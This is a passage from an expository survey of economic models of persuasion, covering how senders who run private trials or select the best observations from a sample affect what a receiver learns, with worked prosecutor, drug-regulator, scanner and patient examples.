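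They point out that cheaper computing should lead editors to demand more supporting analyses, and that appendices in the journal *Econometrica* grew from about 6% of the average paper in 1985 to 21% in 2009. This growth fits the model, although appendices may also have grown for other reasons.

The problem largely disappears when the receiver is equally interested in either answer. Suppose a journal will publish a convincing result for or against a hypothesis that is equally likely to be true or false. The researcher runs trials until two results support the same side, then reports those two. If each trial is right 70% of the time, he reports the correct answer 78% of the time, or 84% if the journal asks for three results. The cost of a trial does not affect these figures as long as he is willing to start, so cheap trials are simply an advantage.

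### Designing a trial that nobody would repeat

A sender who can choose how accurate his trials are has another way to convince the receiver that he is hiding nothing. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, let him design each trial after seeing earlier results and reveal as many outcomes as he likes. They consider only equilibria that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. In all of them, he persuades the receiver less often than he would with public trials, and she gets better information.

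As Herresthal explains, the sender in these equilibria runs a single trial and makes it more informative than a public one so that the receiver can believe he would not run another. Suppose the prosecutor can privately repeat his investigation, at a cost of 5% of what a conviction is worth to him. When the investigation clears a defendant, the prosecutor knows the man is innocent, but another attempt has a 3/7 chance of returning "guilty". He would repeat it until it did, so the judge could not rely on a "guilty" finding.

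The prosecutor has no reason to repeat an investigation that returns "guilty" for at most 5% of innocent defendants, because another attempt would cost at least as much as it was worth to him. If the false-positive rate is exactly 5%, the investigation returns "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, and that finding raises the judge's probability of guilt to 0.90. She convicts 33.5% of defendants instead of 60%, and her verdicts are correct 96.5% of the time instead of 70%.

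If a conviction becomes twice as valuable to him, the cost falls to 2.5% of the prize, so he must halve the false-positive rate, and the judge is right 98% of the time. Felgenhauer and Loerke likewise find that decisions improve as the sender's stakes rise. Higher stakes made the same evidence less convincing in the model with fixed accuracy because the sender could only search for longer, whereas a sender who designs his own trials can make them more accurate.

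The receiver's suspicion also deters the sender from substituting a weaker investigation. Felgenhauer (2017) notes in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* that a receiver who sees an unexpected design may believe the sender is hiding strong evidence against his case. If trials were public, she could not believe this, because she would know she had seen every trial.

That difference matters when the receiver has to spend time or money finding out how a trial worked. The prosecutor's public investigation leaves the judge no better off than acquitting everyone, so she will not spend even a little time or money studying its design. If she does not study it, he might as well run an investigation that always returns "guilty", and she will ignore it. Felgenhauer proves that persuasion then fails completely.

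When trials are private, the sender may still begin with an informative one if trials and checking both cost little enough. If it fails, he sometimes stops and sometimes runs an uninformative trial that always gives a favourable result. The receiver checks some reports and accepts others without checking. Because she suspects that he may be hiding results, the informative trial must be good enough to make checking worthwhile.

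### When both sides gain from secrecy

In the models discussed so far, the sender wants adoption whatever the truth. But a drug company may not want to sell a drug that is very likely to be dangerous, if only because of lawsuits. Herresthal studies a sender who agrees with the receiver when the evidence is strong but has a lower threshold for approval, and she finds that hidden trials can then benefit both sender and receiver.

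Suppose a drug has a 0.6 chance of being safe. The regulator approves at 0.5 or above, while the company wants approval unless the probability falls below 0.15. The company can run up to three free trials, each right 70% of the time. If the trials are public, the company runs none and gets approval at once. Two failures at the start would lower the probability to 0.22, and even a success in the third trial would not raise it back to 0.5, so the regulator would reject a drug that the company still wanted to sell.

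The company can run all three trials in private and withdraw the drug only if all three fail, an outcome that lowers the probability that the drug is good to 0.11. Otherwise it shows the regulator one favourable result. She knows that the company may be hiding up to two failures, but she still puts the probability at 0.69 and approves the drug. She makes the right decision 72% of the time instead of 60%. The company also gains, because it avoids selling some drugs that it would not want to sell.

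A public register would prevent this, but the example assumes a regulator who would approve the drug without any trials. If her initial belief is below her threshold for approval, as the receiver's is in the running example, the company cannot get approval without running trials.

### Hiding only what came last

*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou 2023) restricts what the sender can leave out. Under its rule of "continuous disclosure", a sender who shows his fifth result must also show the first four, but he can hide everything after the fifth. A researcher who reports all the data up to some date and drops the rest would satisfy this rule.

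In Lou's example, a professor negotiates a pay rise with a dean. Both initially believe his research is good with probability 1/5. The dean gives a small rise if her belief is above 2/5 and a big one if it is at least 4/5. A small rise is worth 1 to the professor and a big one 6/5. If the dean could see every test of his research, the professor would choose a test that all good research and 3/8 of bad research passes. Passing raises her belief to 2/5, which Lou treats as enough for a small rise, so he gets a small rise half of the time.

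This plan fails when tests are private, because once he has passed the first test, he can secretly run a decisive second one. If it confirms that his research is good, he shows both results and gets the big rise. If not, he shows only the first and keeps the small rise. The dean expects this, so she takes a report with only the first result as a sign that the second went badly.

His best alternative is a test that only 1/16 of bad research passes. A pass raises the dean's belief that the research is good to 4/5 and earns the researcher the big rise, so he has nothing to gain from further tests. With these numbers he passes a quarter of the time (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/16 = 1/4), although Lou's draft gives 40%. His expected payoff falls from 0.5 with public tests to 0.3.

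Lou argues that the order of the tests does not matter for the analysis. The professor can fail the first of his two tests, pass only the first, or pass both. One test with three outcomes would give him the same information, as long as he could report either of the last two simply as "passed the first". Any sequence of private tests therefore corresponds to a single test plus a set of vaguer reports of its outcome. Lou calls his draft preliminary and illustrates this equivalence without giving the proof.

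The sender then chooses a single test that leaves him with no wish to learn more in secret. With two possible states, each final belief must either be certain or give him at least as high a payoff as the better of the two certainties. Among the tests that meet this condition, he picks the one with the highest expected payoff.

Under Lou's condition, the sender in the running example can get the full 60% that he could get in public, even if trials are free. He can run them in private until he has one more success than failures, then show the whole record. He gains nothing from further good news, because adoption at a belief of 0.5 is worth as much to him as adoption at 1. He cannot hide an early failure and start again, because showing any later success would also reveal the failure. Without the condition, he could not persuade her at all if trials were free and of fixed accuracy. The condition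 helps him, but it leaves her right only 70% of the time.

### How the assumptions differ

| Model | When the sender decides how much to test | Who sets the accuracy | What he can hide | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | In advance | Fixed | Any result | He does extra research, discloses it and is worse off |
| Felgenhauer and Schulte | After each result | Fixed | Any result | He persuades her if she asks for enough successes and he would sometimes quit |
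| Felgenhauer and Loerke | After each result | The sender | Any result | He runs one good trial and persuades her less often |
| Herresthal | After each result, up to a deadline | Fixed | Any result | Both can gain if he also wants to stop bad products |
| Lou | After each result | The sender | Only the latest results | He chooses a test that he would not want to add to |

The outcome also depends on what the sender can prove. Felgenhauer and Schulte describe work by Brocas and Carrillo in which the sender runs private trials and then makes a verifiable report of his overall belief. Unravelling then gives the receiver the same information as public trials would, because she no longer has to guess how many results the report is based on. Secrecy does not always help the receiver. Herresthal describes a 2018 model by Janssen in which the sender knows the truth before he starts testing, and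 the receiver never does better when the trials are hidden.

Her defence in these models depends on knowing what a trial costs the sender. Suppose she thinks each one costs him 20% of the prize and asks for two favourable results, but the true figure is 5%. He will always continue until he has two successes. Her belief will be 0.5 when it should be 0.3, and she will adopt every treatment he tests. She may also be unsure how many trials he can run. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, and Dai and colleagues reach different conclusions about whether he can still get his commitment payoff in that case.

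## Models in which the receiver cannot tell how many trials were possible

In the running example, one favourable result persuades the receiver only if she knows the sender ran a single trial. If she thinks that he was equally likely to have been able to run one trial or two, and that he would have reported any success, her belief is 0.46 and she declines, even if he could run only one.

A sender's capacity is the largest number of trials he can run. In the models below, trials are free up to that number, and he can design each one however he likes.

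### Using up a known capacity

Suppose the prosecutor's public investigation has returned "guilty", which brings the judge's probability of guilt to 0.5, and both of them know that the laboratory has enough blood left for exactly two more tests. The judge may suspect that the prosecutor used the blood for tests that cleared the defendant and hid the results. He can rule this out by ordering two pointless tests, such as checks that the sample is human blood, and showing her both results. These results don't bear on guilt, but they account for all the blood, so she knows that no result is missing.

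Dai and colleagues prove that if the receiver knows the sender can run at most t private trials, the sender gets his commitment payoff in every equilibrium (a combination of strategies and beliefs in which neither side could gain by acting differently). The sender shows t outcomes, including uninformative ones, and the receiver takes his public trial at face value.

A judge who knows only the maximum number of tests may still be unable to tell whether the prosecutor has hidden a result. If the laboratory has enough blood for either one more test or two, a prosecutor who shows one result may have had enough for only one test, or may have run two and hidden the second result.

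### A public trial followed by private ones

In the model of Dai and colleagues, the sender starts with a public trial of his own design. He then learns how many further trials he can run, which may be none. He runs as many as he likes, one at a time and in private, and shows the receiver whichever results he chooses. He cares only about what she does, whatever the truth.

Their main example has a receiver who chooses action 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals the number she chooses. The receiver could be a hospital manager deciding how many scanners to buy from a company, the sender. She buys none if she thinks the probability that the scanners work is below 1/3, three if she thinks it is above 2/3, and two if it is in between.

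Suppose the public trial leaves the manager believing there is a 1/2 chance that the scanners work, so she plans to buy two. The company could now secretly run a decisive trial, one that always reveals the truth. If the scanners work, the company shows her the result and sells three. If they don't, it says nothing and still sells two. The manager knows the company has this incentive, so she cannot treat silence as a sign that there was no further trial. Dai and colleagues call a belief of 1/2 non-credible for this reason. They define a belief as credible if the sender does at least as well at that belief as he would by proving any state that it leaves possible.

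A belief of 3/4 is credible because the manager already buys three scanners and no further evidence could make her buy more. A belief of 0 is credible because she is certain the scanners do not work, and no later trial can change that. Every belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible.

### What the uncertainty costs the sender

As in the running example, the manager initially believes that the scanner works with probability 0.3. If the company could promise to run no further trials, its best public trial would pass every scanner that works and 6/7 of those that do not. The 0.9 probability of a pass is high, but a pass would still raise her belief to 1/3, and she would buy two scanners. The company would expect to sell 1.8 scanners, compared with 0.9 if it revealed the truth.

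Now suppose there is an even chance that the company can privately run one decisive trial. If she kept buying two scanners after silence, a company that could run the trial would do so and report the result only if the scanners worked. Silence would then lower her belief that they work from 1/3 to 0.2, and she would buy none.

The company can do better by making the public trial stricter, so that a pass raises her belief to 4/9. If it has a private trial, it designs the trial so that a pass raises her belief to 2/3 and a fail reveals that the scanners do not work. It shows her the result only if the scanners pass. If it shows her nothing, her belief now falls from 4/9 to exactly 1/3, and she still buys two. The company expects to sell 1.575 scanners, the most it can expect in any equilibrium. The other rows of the table come from the same formula, which Dai and colleagues derive for examples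 of this kind.

| Chance that the company can run one private trial | Highest expected sales in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 |
| 25% | 1.69 |
| 50% | 1.58 |
| 67% | 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.58 |
| 100% | 1.80 |

Sales are lowest in the middle of the table, where the manager is unsure whether the company has a private trial. They are higher when it almost certainly has one, because the company can use that trial on an uninformative test and show her the result, as the prosecutor did with the blood. In that case, only the rare company without a private trial cannot show that it is hiding nothing.

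The manager gains from the uncertainty. Under the company's ideal plan, she buys only when she is indifferent between two scanners and none, so the evidence does not benefit her. With an even chance of a private trial, her belief sometimes reaches 2/3, where buying is clearly better than not buying.

### Imitating a sender with fewer trials

No cleverer plan can get the company back to 1.8. The public trial that achieves this figure is the only optimal one, so an equilibrium worth 1.8 would have to leave the manager's belief at 1/3 whenever the scanners work, whatever the company's capacity, and she would then buy two.

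A company that can run one more private trial than another can copy everything the other company does, then run a decisive trial and show the result only if the scanners work. If they work, it sells three scanners instead of two. Otherwise, it sells the same number as the company it copied. The scanners work with probability 0.3, so its expected sales are at least 0.3 scanners higher.

The argument repeats for each extra trial. If capacities from 0 to 11 are all possible, a company that can run 11 trials must expect to sell at least 3.3 more scanners than one that can run none. The manager never buys more than three, so an equilibrium worth 1.8 is impossible. The table shows that capacities of zero and one are enough to rule it out in this example, but the longer chain of imitation also works in cases where two capacities are not enough.

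Dai and colleagues generalize this argument. Their first theorem applies when the sender always prefers higher actions and the receiver prefers them more strongly in better states. If the sender's best public trial leads only to credible beliefs, some equilibrium gives him his commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about his capacity. If it leads to even one non-credible belief, then for some beliefs about his capacity, his payoff in every equilibrium is at least a fixed amount below his commitment payoff. One such belief is that his capacity is equally likely to be any number of trials from zero to some large n.

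The second theorem does not require actions and states to have such an order. It applies if, in some state, the sender would rather prove that state than accept any belief his best trial can produce there. He then gets less than his commitment payoff whenever the receiver's belief about his capacity is sufficiently spread out. The scanner company meets this condition when the manager's initial belief is below 1/3. If her initial belief is 1/2, the company's best trial moves it to 1/3 or 2/3, so a company with working scanners sometimes sells three anyway and the condition fails.

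The third theorem shows that if the receiver is nearly certain of the sender's capacity, he can get close to his commitment payoff in some equilibrium. His loss relative to that payoff is at most proportional to the probability that she is wrong about his capacity.

Moderate uncertainty can even be harmless when the best trial leads to non-credible beliefs. Dai and colleagues give an example with actions 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, belief thresholds at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a prior of 3/8. The sender has one private trial with probability 2/3 and otherwise none, and the public trial is uninformative. If he has a trial, he runs one that every good product and 3/5 of bad ones pass, and he shows only a pass. The receiver's belief rises to 1/2 after a pass and falls to 1/4 after silence, each half of the time. The sender would have chosen the same split with full commitment. He can achieve it here because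 the chance that he had no trial keeps the receiver's belief after silence just high enough for her to choose action 2. If he had a trial and made it decisive instead, his expected payoff would fall from 2.75 to 2.56.

### The prosecutor again

In the running example, the judge can only convict or acquit. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves her with a probability of guilt of either 0 or 0.5. Both beliefs are credible. At 0.5 she already convicts, so he has nothing to gain from further tests, and at 0 she is certain that the defendant is innocent, so further tests would not change her mind. In the best equilibrium, she still convicts 60% of defendants, however unsure she is about how many tests he could have run.

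But there can be other equilibria. If the judge thinks that any number of further tests is possible, even if most numbers are very unlikely, she may respond to every inconclusive report by assuming that the prosecutor hid a test that cleared the defendant. The prosecutor then has to reveal the truth at the outset, and she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. Dai and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists whenever infinitely many capacities have positive probability. The usual methods of ruling out implausible equilibria do little to narrow down which one to expect.

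### Persuasion when every trial is private

Arieli and Stewart drop the public trial. Their sender can always run at least one trial, but only he knows how many he can run, and he can show any selection of the results. They find that he can still get his commitment payoff if the receiver has a "punishing action", a response that he likes no better, in any state, than the actions she would take under his ideal plan. If the sender cares only about her action, the one he likes least in that plan is always a punishing action.

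When the sender's preferences take this simple form, he runs the same trial as often as he can and shows only the best outcome. The trial has to provide stronger evidence than the one he would run in public, because the receiver will discount the result, knowing he may have repeated the trial.

To apply the method to the prosecutor, suppose he can run one investigation with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on, or two on average. He designs an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/11 of the innocent ones, runs it as many times as he can and shows the judge a single "guilty" finding if he has one. If the judge assumed he had run only one investigation, that finding would raise her belief in the defendant's guilt to 0.61. But with repetition, an innocent defendant has a 3/7 chance of producing at least one such finding,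 the same as in the public investigation. Allowing for this, the judge arrives at a belief of 0.5 and convicts, so the prosecutor again obtains convictions for 60% of defendants. If he could run ten investigations on average, each would have to return "guilty" for only 7% of innocent defendants.

In Felgenhauer and Loerke's model he could not do this, because he could always pay for another attempt. Here he has a limited number of attempts, and the judge knows the probability of each possible limit.

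The judge has to know accurately how many investigations the prosecutor can run. If she thinks he can run two on average when the true figure is ten, she convicts 85% of defendants, and only 35% of those she convicts are guilty.

The prosecutor's ideal plan also requires that he always have at least one investigation. When he has none, he must stay silent, so silence must lead to acquittal. The plan convicts every guilty defendant, so even a small chance of having no investigation rules it out. If that chance is 10%, he can convict at most 54% of defendants. Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action can still get his commitment payoff if, in every state, the chance of having no trials is at most the probability that his ideal plan leads to the worst action for him. A scanner company whose manager starts with a belief of 1/2 meets this condition if the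 chance is at most 1/3.

Without a punishing action, the result can fail for a reason much like the one in Dai and colleagues' proof. Suppose the owner of a used car wants to sell it if it is bad but would rather keep it if it is good. Under his ideal plan, he always sells a good car, because this persuades buyers to sometimes take a bad one. If he has a second trial, he can secretly learn which kind he has and say nothing when the car is good. The buyer can punish him only by refusing to buy, which is what the owner of a good car wants.

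Repetition and selection can also reverse the meaning of a result. In one of Arieli and Stewart's examples, the receiver knows the sender has three trials, the prior is 1/2, and the sender wants her to lean towards the truth without taking an extreme action. He uses one trial to learn the truth and the other two to run copies of a weak trial that points slightly in the wrong direction. If either copy produces a result that recommends the right action, he shows her that result. Taken at face value, it would lower her belief in the true state from 0.50 to 0.42, but the correct belief is 2/3 because he is more likely to choose that result when that state is the true one.

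### What she may believe after a surprise

The two papers appear to disagree about the scanner company. Arieli and Stewart's main result implies that the company can sell 1.8 scanners on average without any commitment, provided that it always has at least one trial. Dai and colleagues' theorems imply that it cannot do so if the manager is unsure enough about its capacity. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about what the manager may believe after an unexpected report.

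Arieli and Stewart's main result uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires the receiver to apply Bayes' rule to reports that occur in equilibrium but lets her believe anything after any other report. Suppose the manager expects one pass from a particular weak trial, and the company instead shows her conclusive proof that the scanners work. She may conclude that they do not work and buy none. The company therefore has no reason to show her the proof, and its ideal plan is an equilibrium.

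Dai and colleagues use a stricter concept called perfect extended Bayesian equilibrium, which requires the buyer to give zero probability to any state that a disclosed result has ruled out. If the company proves that the scanners work, she must believe it and buy three. The company is therefore tempted again to run a decisive trial in secret, and the ideal plan fails. The concept also requires her to take the results at face value if the company shows as many as its highest possible capacity allows.

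Arieli and Stewart have since added a version of their result in which the receiver must also give zero probability to any state that the evidence rules out. The sender still gets his commitment payoff if, for every set of states that the evidence could leave open, she could reasonably choose an action that punishes him. When he cares only about her action, this condition matches Dai and colleagues' requirement that every belief in the ideal plan be credible. The prosecutor meets this condition, but the scanner company does not.

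The other differences between the models matter less. All of Dai and colleagues' results except the third theorem hold without the public trial, provided that the sender can always run at least one private trial. Arieli and Stewart's sender chooses all his trials at once, but their results also hold if he chooses them one by one. They also let the sender's payoff depend on the truth as well as on the receiver's action. In one example, a consumer gathers evidence about what a product is worth to him and decides what to show a monopolist seller. If the product is worth 2 to him with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise, the seller charges 2 without evidence, and he gains nothing. His ideal plan would sometimes persuade her to charge 1, for an average gain of 0.4. He can achieve this even under the requirement to respect evidence, because she can respond to any unexpected report by charging the highest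 value that it has not ruled out.

The stricter concept suits evidence that can settle a question by itself, such as a DNA test that excludes a suspect. A judge is unlikely to conclude that a man is innocent because proof of his guilt reached her unexpectedly. The weak concept comes closer to describing a regulator that considers only the analysis in a registered protocol and rejects everything else, however impressive. But that regulator has bound itself to a rule, which neither model allows the receiver to do.

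Most trials, including those in the running example, are noisy and rule nothing out, so requiring the receiver to respect what the evidence has ruled out does not constrain her beliefs. If there is also no limit on how many trials the sender can run, she can always suppose that he hid enough bad results to cancel the good ones. She may then dismiss a result that has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, but not one that cannot be wrong, and the sender's commitment payoff can depend on that difference.

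## Models of showing the best observations from a larger sample

A sender who runs only one trial can still choose which of its observations to show. A company might treat ten patients and report only the one who improved most. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask whether the highest observations from a presample (the larger set from which the sender picks) are more or less informative to the receiver than the same number of random ones. The receiver would always do at least as well seeing the whole presample. But if she can see only one patient's result, and knows how many patients the sender chose from, the best result can be more informative than a random one.

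### The best of five patients

Suppose each patient's improvement is the treatment's effect plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The effect is 0 if the treatment is useless and 1.05 if it works. Someone who judged the treatment by whether one random patient improved by more than 0.525, the midpoint, would be right 70% of the time, as in the running example.

The receiver initially puts the probability that the treatment works at 0.3 and adopts it only if that probability reaches 0.5, so a result just above the midpoint is not enough for her. She does best by adopting if a randomly chosen patient improves by at least 1.33. She is then right 75.3% of the time, compared with 70% if she never adopted.

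If the company shows her the best of five patients, and she knows this, she should raise her cutoff to 1.98, because the best of five improves by 1.16 on average even if the treatment is useless. The best of five also varies less than a single random patient, with a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1. This makes her decisions more accurate, and she is now right 80.6% of the time.

Di Tillio and colleagues make such comparisons with a criterion called accuracy, which builds on work by the statistician Erich Lehmann. They match each cutoff for the random patient with the cutoff for the selected patient that lets through the same share of useless treatments. The selected patient is more accurate if the matched cutoff misses fewer treatments that work, whatever the first cutoff and the two possible effects. In the example, a cutoff of 1.33 for a random patient lets through 9% of useless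 treatments and misses 61% of those that work. A cutoff of 2.08 for the best of five also lets through 9% but misses only 44%.

Greater accuracy helps the receiver in any decision where better states favour higher actions, such as approving a drug, choosing a dose or estimating an effect.

### Why the shape of the noise matters

Let F(x) be the probability that one draw of noise is at most x. The best of k draws is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^k. Taking logarithms gives

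−ln F(x)^k = k × (−ln F(x)).

Choosing the best of k draws therefore multiplies the curve −ln F by k. The curve falls as x rises. If it falls by the same proportion at every step, multiplying by k only moves it to the right. If it falls by a larger proportion at each step, the best draw comes from a steeper part of the curve, where the possible values lie closer together.

Di Tillio and colleagues' first theorem turns this into a test for the case where only one observation is reported. A larger presample always helps the receiver if ln(−ln F) is concave (its slope falls as x rises) and always harms her if it is convex.

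- **Gumbel noise** is the boundary case. Here F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), so −ln F = e^(−x), which falls by a factor of 2.72 with every unit of x. The best of k draws has the distribution F(x − ln k), the original one moved up by ln k. The receiver subtracts 0.69 for two draws, 1.61 for five or 2.30 for ten, and is back where she started.
- **Normal noise** passes the test. The curve falls by a factor of 7.5 between 1 and 2 and by a factor of 17 between 2 and 3.
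- **Exponential noise** fails it. Here F(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for positive x, and the curve falls by a factor of 3.15 between 1 and 2 but only 2.85 between 2 and 3.

The table applies the same prior, threshold and gap between effects to all three kinds of noise.

| What the receiver sees | Normal: standard deviation | Normal: right decisions | Gumbel: standard deviation | Gumbel: right decisions | Exponential: standard deviation | Exponential: right decisions |
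|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patient | 1.00 | 75.3% | 1.28 | 70.8% | 1.00 | 75.5% |
| Best of 2 | 0.83 | 77.5% | 1.28 | 70.8% | 1.12 | 71.4% |
| Best of 5 | 0.67 | 80.6% | 1.28 | 70.8% | 1.21 | 71.0% |
| Best of 10 | 0.59 | 83.0% | 1.28 | 70.8% | 1.24 | 70.9% |

With exponential noise, the best of ten leaves her barely better off than if she had ignored the evidence.

When the sender reports several observations, a high second-best result may add little to a high best one, because the two tend to rise and fall together. The second theorem therefore uses a stronger condition, based on the reverse hazard rate. This is f(x)/F(x), the density of results at x divided by the probability of a result no higher than x. For any two states θ′ > θ, consider the ratio

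[f(x|θ′)/F(x|θ′)] ÷ [f(x|θ)/F(x|θ)].

A larger presample helps the receiver if this ratio rises with x, and harms her if the ratio falls with x and the highest possible result is the same in every state. When the noise is added to the effect, she gains if the logarithm of the reverse hazard rate, ln(f/F), is concave, and loses if it is convex and the noise has no upper limit. The reverse hazard rate is e^(−x) for Gumbel noise, which makes its logarithm linear, and 1/(e^x − 1) for exponential noise, which makes its logarithm convex. For normal noise the logarithm is concave. The results for all three distributions therefore match the earlier ones.

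### The worst patient, and patients above a bar

The best and the worst observation cannot both be less informative than a random one. Suppose the sender tosses a coin to decide whether to show the better or the worse of two patients. If the receiver does not know which she is seeing, this is the same as seeing a random patient, and telling her which it is cannot make her decisions worse. With exponential noise, the better of two patients is less informative than a random one, but the noise in the worse of two has a standard deviation of only 0.5.

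Showing the first patient to clear a fixed bar affects the receiver differently from showing the best of a fixed number. Suppose the company keeps treating patients until one improves by at least 1, then reports that patient. The receiver learns nothing from the patient clearing the bar, because the company would have continued until someone did. The number of patients treated would be informative, but she does not see it. With normal noise she is right 71.5% of the time, less than with a random patient. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that raising such a bar always harms her when the noise is normal, although enlarging a known presample always helps.

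### If she does not know how many patients there were

A naive receiver treats the best patient as if chosen at random. With normal noise, she overestimates the effect by an average of 0.56 for the best of two patients, 1.16 for the best of five and 1.54 for the best of ten. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared error.

| Presample | Naive receiver's typical error | Informed receiver's typical error | Naive receiver's right decisions |
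|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75.3% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 76.6% |
| 5 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 70.8% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.59 | 56.6% |

With two patients and noise that is symmetric around zero, her upward bias exactly cancels the benefit of the smaller spread. The noise in the better of two draws has the same average square as the noise in the worse one, and a random draw has that average too because it is equally likely to be either. Di Tillio and colleagues find a similar balance for decisions. If a naive receiver is initially indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and noise is symmetric, replacing a single random draw with the better of two raises her false positives exactly as much as it lowers her missed effects.

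In the running example, she even gains slightly with two patients, because she starts out against adoption and the bias corrects some of her mistaken rejections. But with ten patients she would do better to ignore the report. As the presample grows, she eventually adopts everything and is right only 30% of the time.

A receiver may know that selection is possible but not how much took place. An earlier draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that this uncertainty always harms her when the noise is Gumbel, because she does not know how much to subtract to correct for selection. If one draw and ten draws are equally likely, the standard deviation of what she sees rises from 1.28 to 1.72.

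With normal noise, the receiver can still benefit from selection when she is moderately uncertain about the sample size. If the company is equally likely to have had one patient or ten, she is right 78% of the time, compared with 79% if she always knew which and 75% if she always saw a random patient. Di Tillio and colleagues find that when the presample is equally likely to be one or two, she often still does better than with random data, especially if she starts out strongly against acceptance. They have no general result on how much uncertainty she can tolerate.

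When she is unsure how many patients the company tested, a better result can also make her less confident in the treatment. If one patient and ten are equally likely, an improvement of 0.5 leaves her belief at 0.23, but an improvement of 1.2 lowers it to 0.17. A result of 0.5 has about an 80% chance of having come from a company with one patient, while 1.2 is a common result for the best of ten patients on a useless treatment. If her action depended on her exact belief, a company with both results would prefer to show the lower one, and the usual assumption that it always shows its best result would fail.

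### Very large presamples

By the third theorem, a receiver who sees only the best of an enormous presample approaches full information, even from a single reported observation, if and only if the hazard rate, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), grows without limit. The hazard rate is the density of results at x divided by the probability of a result higher than x. It grows without limit for normal noise, and for any noise with a fixed ceiling and the regular shape that the paper assumes. With a ceiling, the noise in the best of many draws is almost at its maximum, so the receiver can subtract the ceiling from the result to find the effect.

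If the hazard rate levels off at 1/α, the receiver's information approaches that of one observation with Gumbel noise whose spread is α times the standard one. For exponential noise α is 1, so the last column of the earlier table falls towards the Gumbel figure of 70.8%. Logistic noise, which has slightly heavier tails than normal noise, has the same limit, but selection helps the receiver because the noise's standard deviation falls from 1.81 towards 1.28 as the sample grows. Since some noise always remains, selection never reveals the truth.

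With normal noise, the best result approaches full information very slowly as the sample grows. The best of ten patients' results has about the same standard deviation as the average of three random ones. The sender would need about a million patients to reduce the best result's standard deviation to a quarter of a single patient's, which the average of sixteen random results would also achieve.

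The limit is also sensitive to the tail of the noise distribution. Di Tillio and colleagues consider noise with density proportional to exp(−|x|^γ). The receiver eventually learns everything if γ is even slightly above 1, but not if it is exactly 1. A receiver would struggle to tell these cases apart in real data, because the difference appears only in rare extreme results.

The hazard rate also explains why hidden trials were so damaging in the running example. There, one result can multiply the odds by at most 7/3, and a useless treatment soon produces such a result. With normal noise, the multiplier has no maximum. An improvement of 3 in one random patient multiplies the odds by 13 and an improvement of 5 by 109, and a useless treatment rarely produces either, even in a fairly large presample. Di Tillio and colleagues show that, when noise is added to the effect, the hazard rate grows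 without limit exactly when the likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

### Why the receiver might ask for only one result

In Di Tillio and colleagues' game, the sender sees k observations and must report exactly n of them. In one equilibrium, he reports the n highest and the receiver allows for this. If he could report as many as he liked, he would disclose all k, through the same unravelling as in Henry's model.

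The receiver may want to prevent this if she has to pay to read and check each observation. If the hazard rate is unbounded and the sender can collect data cheaply, she can do better by asking for one observation of his choice than by asking for any number of random ones. He then has a reason to collect a large presample, which makes the observation he chooses informative and leaves him with most of the cost of the research.

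Felgenhauer and Schulte found that limiting the number of reported results could make persuasion impossible when trials are cheap. Their trials have a fixed accuracy, so each success is worth the same however many attempts it took. In Di Tillio and colleagues' model, a limit helps because both the size and the direction of a result carry information.

Di Tillio and colleagues find that, with normal noise, selection that the receiver anticipates helps the sender if she is initially inclined to reject and hurts him if she is inclined to accept. If her prior is 0.3, showing her the best of ten patients instead of a random one raises the chance of adoption from 18% to 29%. If her prior is 0.7, it lowers the chance from 82% to 76%, because better evidence is more likely to change her mind. With Gumbel noise, selection does not change the chance, so he wastes whatever he spends on the larger presample.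 Like Henry's sender, he still spends it because she expects him to.

### Patients, exam questions and jurors

In a drug trial, a biased researcher could give the treatment to the healthiest patients and use the sickest as controls. Suppose he has two patients, knows how each would fare without treatment, and treats the healthier one. If the receiver knows what he did and how patients' health varies, the treated patient's result has a standard deviation of 0.83, compared with 1 under random assignment. She can also learn from the control patient, because if the sicker patient did unusually well, the healthier one would probably have done well without treatment too. Allowing for this brings the standard deviation down to about 0.73. Under random assignment, she would learn nothing from the control, because in this model she already knows how untreated patients fare on average.

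Real trials need controls because nobody knows that average in advance. Even with a control, the difference between the treated patient and the control would have a standard deviation of 0.85 under this biased assignment, compared with 1.41 under random assignment. But the receiver would have to subtract 1.13 from the difference to correct for the bias, and that figure depends on how much patients vary and how well the researcher could rank them. If the company's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.5 with patients' actual results, choosing the best forecast out of ten would reduce the standard deviation from 1 to just 0.91. Randomisation gives the receiver a less precise comparison in this example, but the comparison is unbiased even if she knows none of this.

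An examiner is more likely to know k, because she sets the number of questions. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive exam for teachers, candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. This choice reduces the standard deviation of the result from 1 to 0.83 if candidates can predict their performance exactly, the subjects are equally hard and the noise is normal. With exponential noise, the choice would make the exam less informative. AI developers who report the best of several benchmark runs make a similar selection, although readers may not know how many runs there were.

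A jury challenge involves two senders with opposite interests. In Di Tillio and colleagues' version, the judge relies on one juror's opinion of the defendant's guilt, and the two lawyers can predict every candidate's opinion. The number of candidates is odd. The prosecutor strikes those least convinced of guilt and the defence strikes an equal number of those most convinced, which leaves the juror with the median opinion. With standard normal noise, the median of three opinions has a standard deviation of 0.67 and the median of five 0.54. The median is also unbiased when the noise is symmetric, so a judge who knows nothing about the challenges makes no systematic error, although she could if there were only one sender.

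### Choosing the site, the patient or the trial

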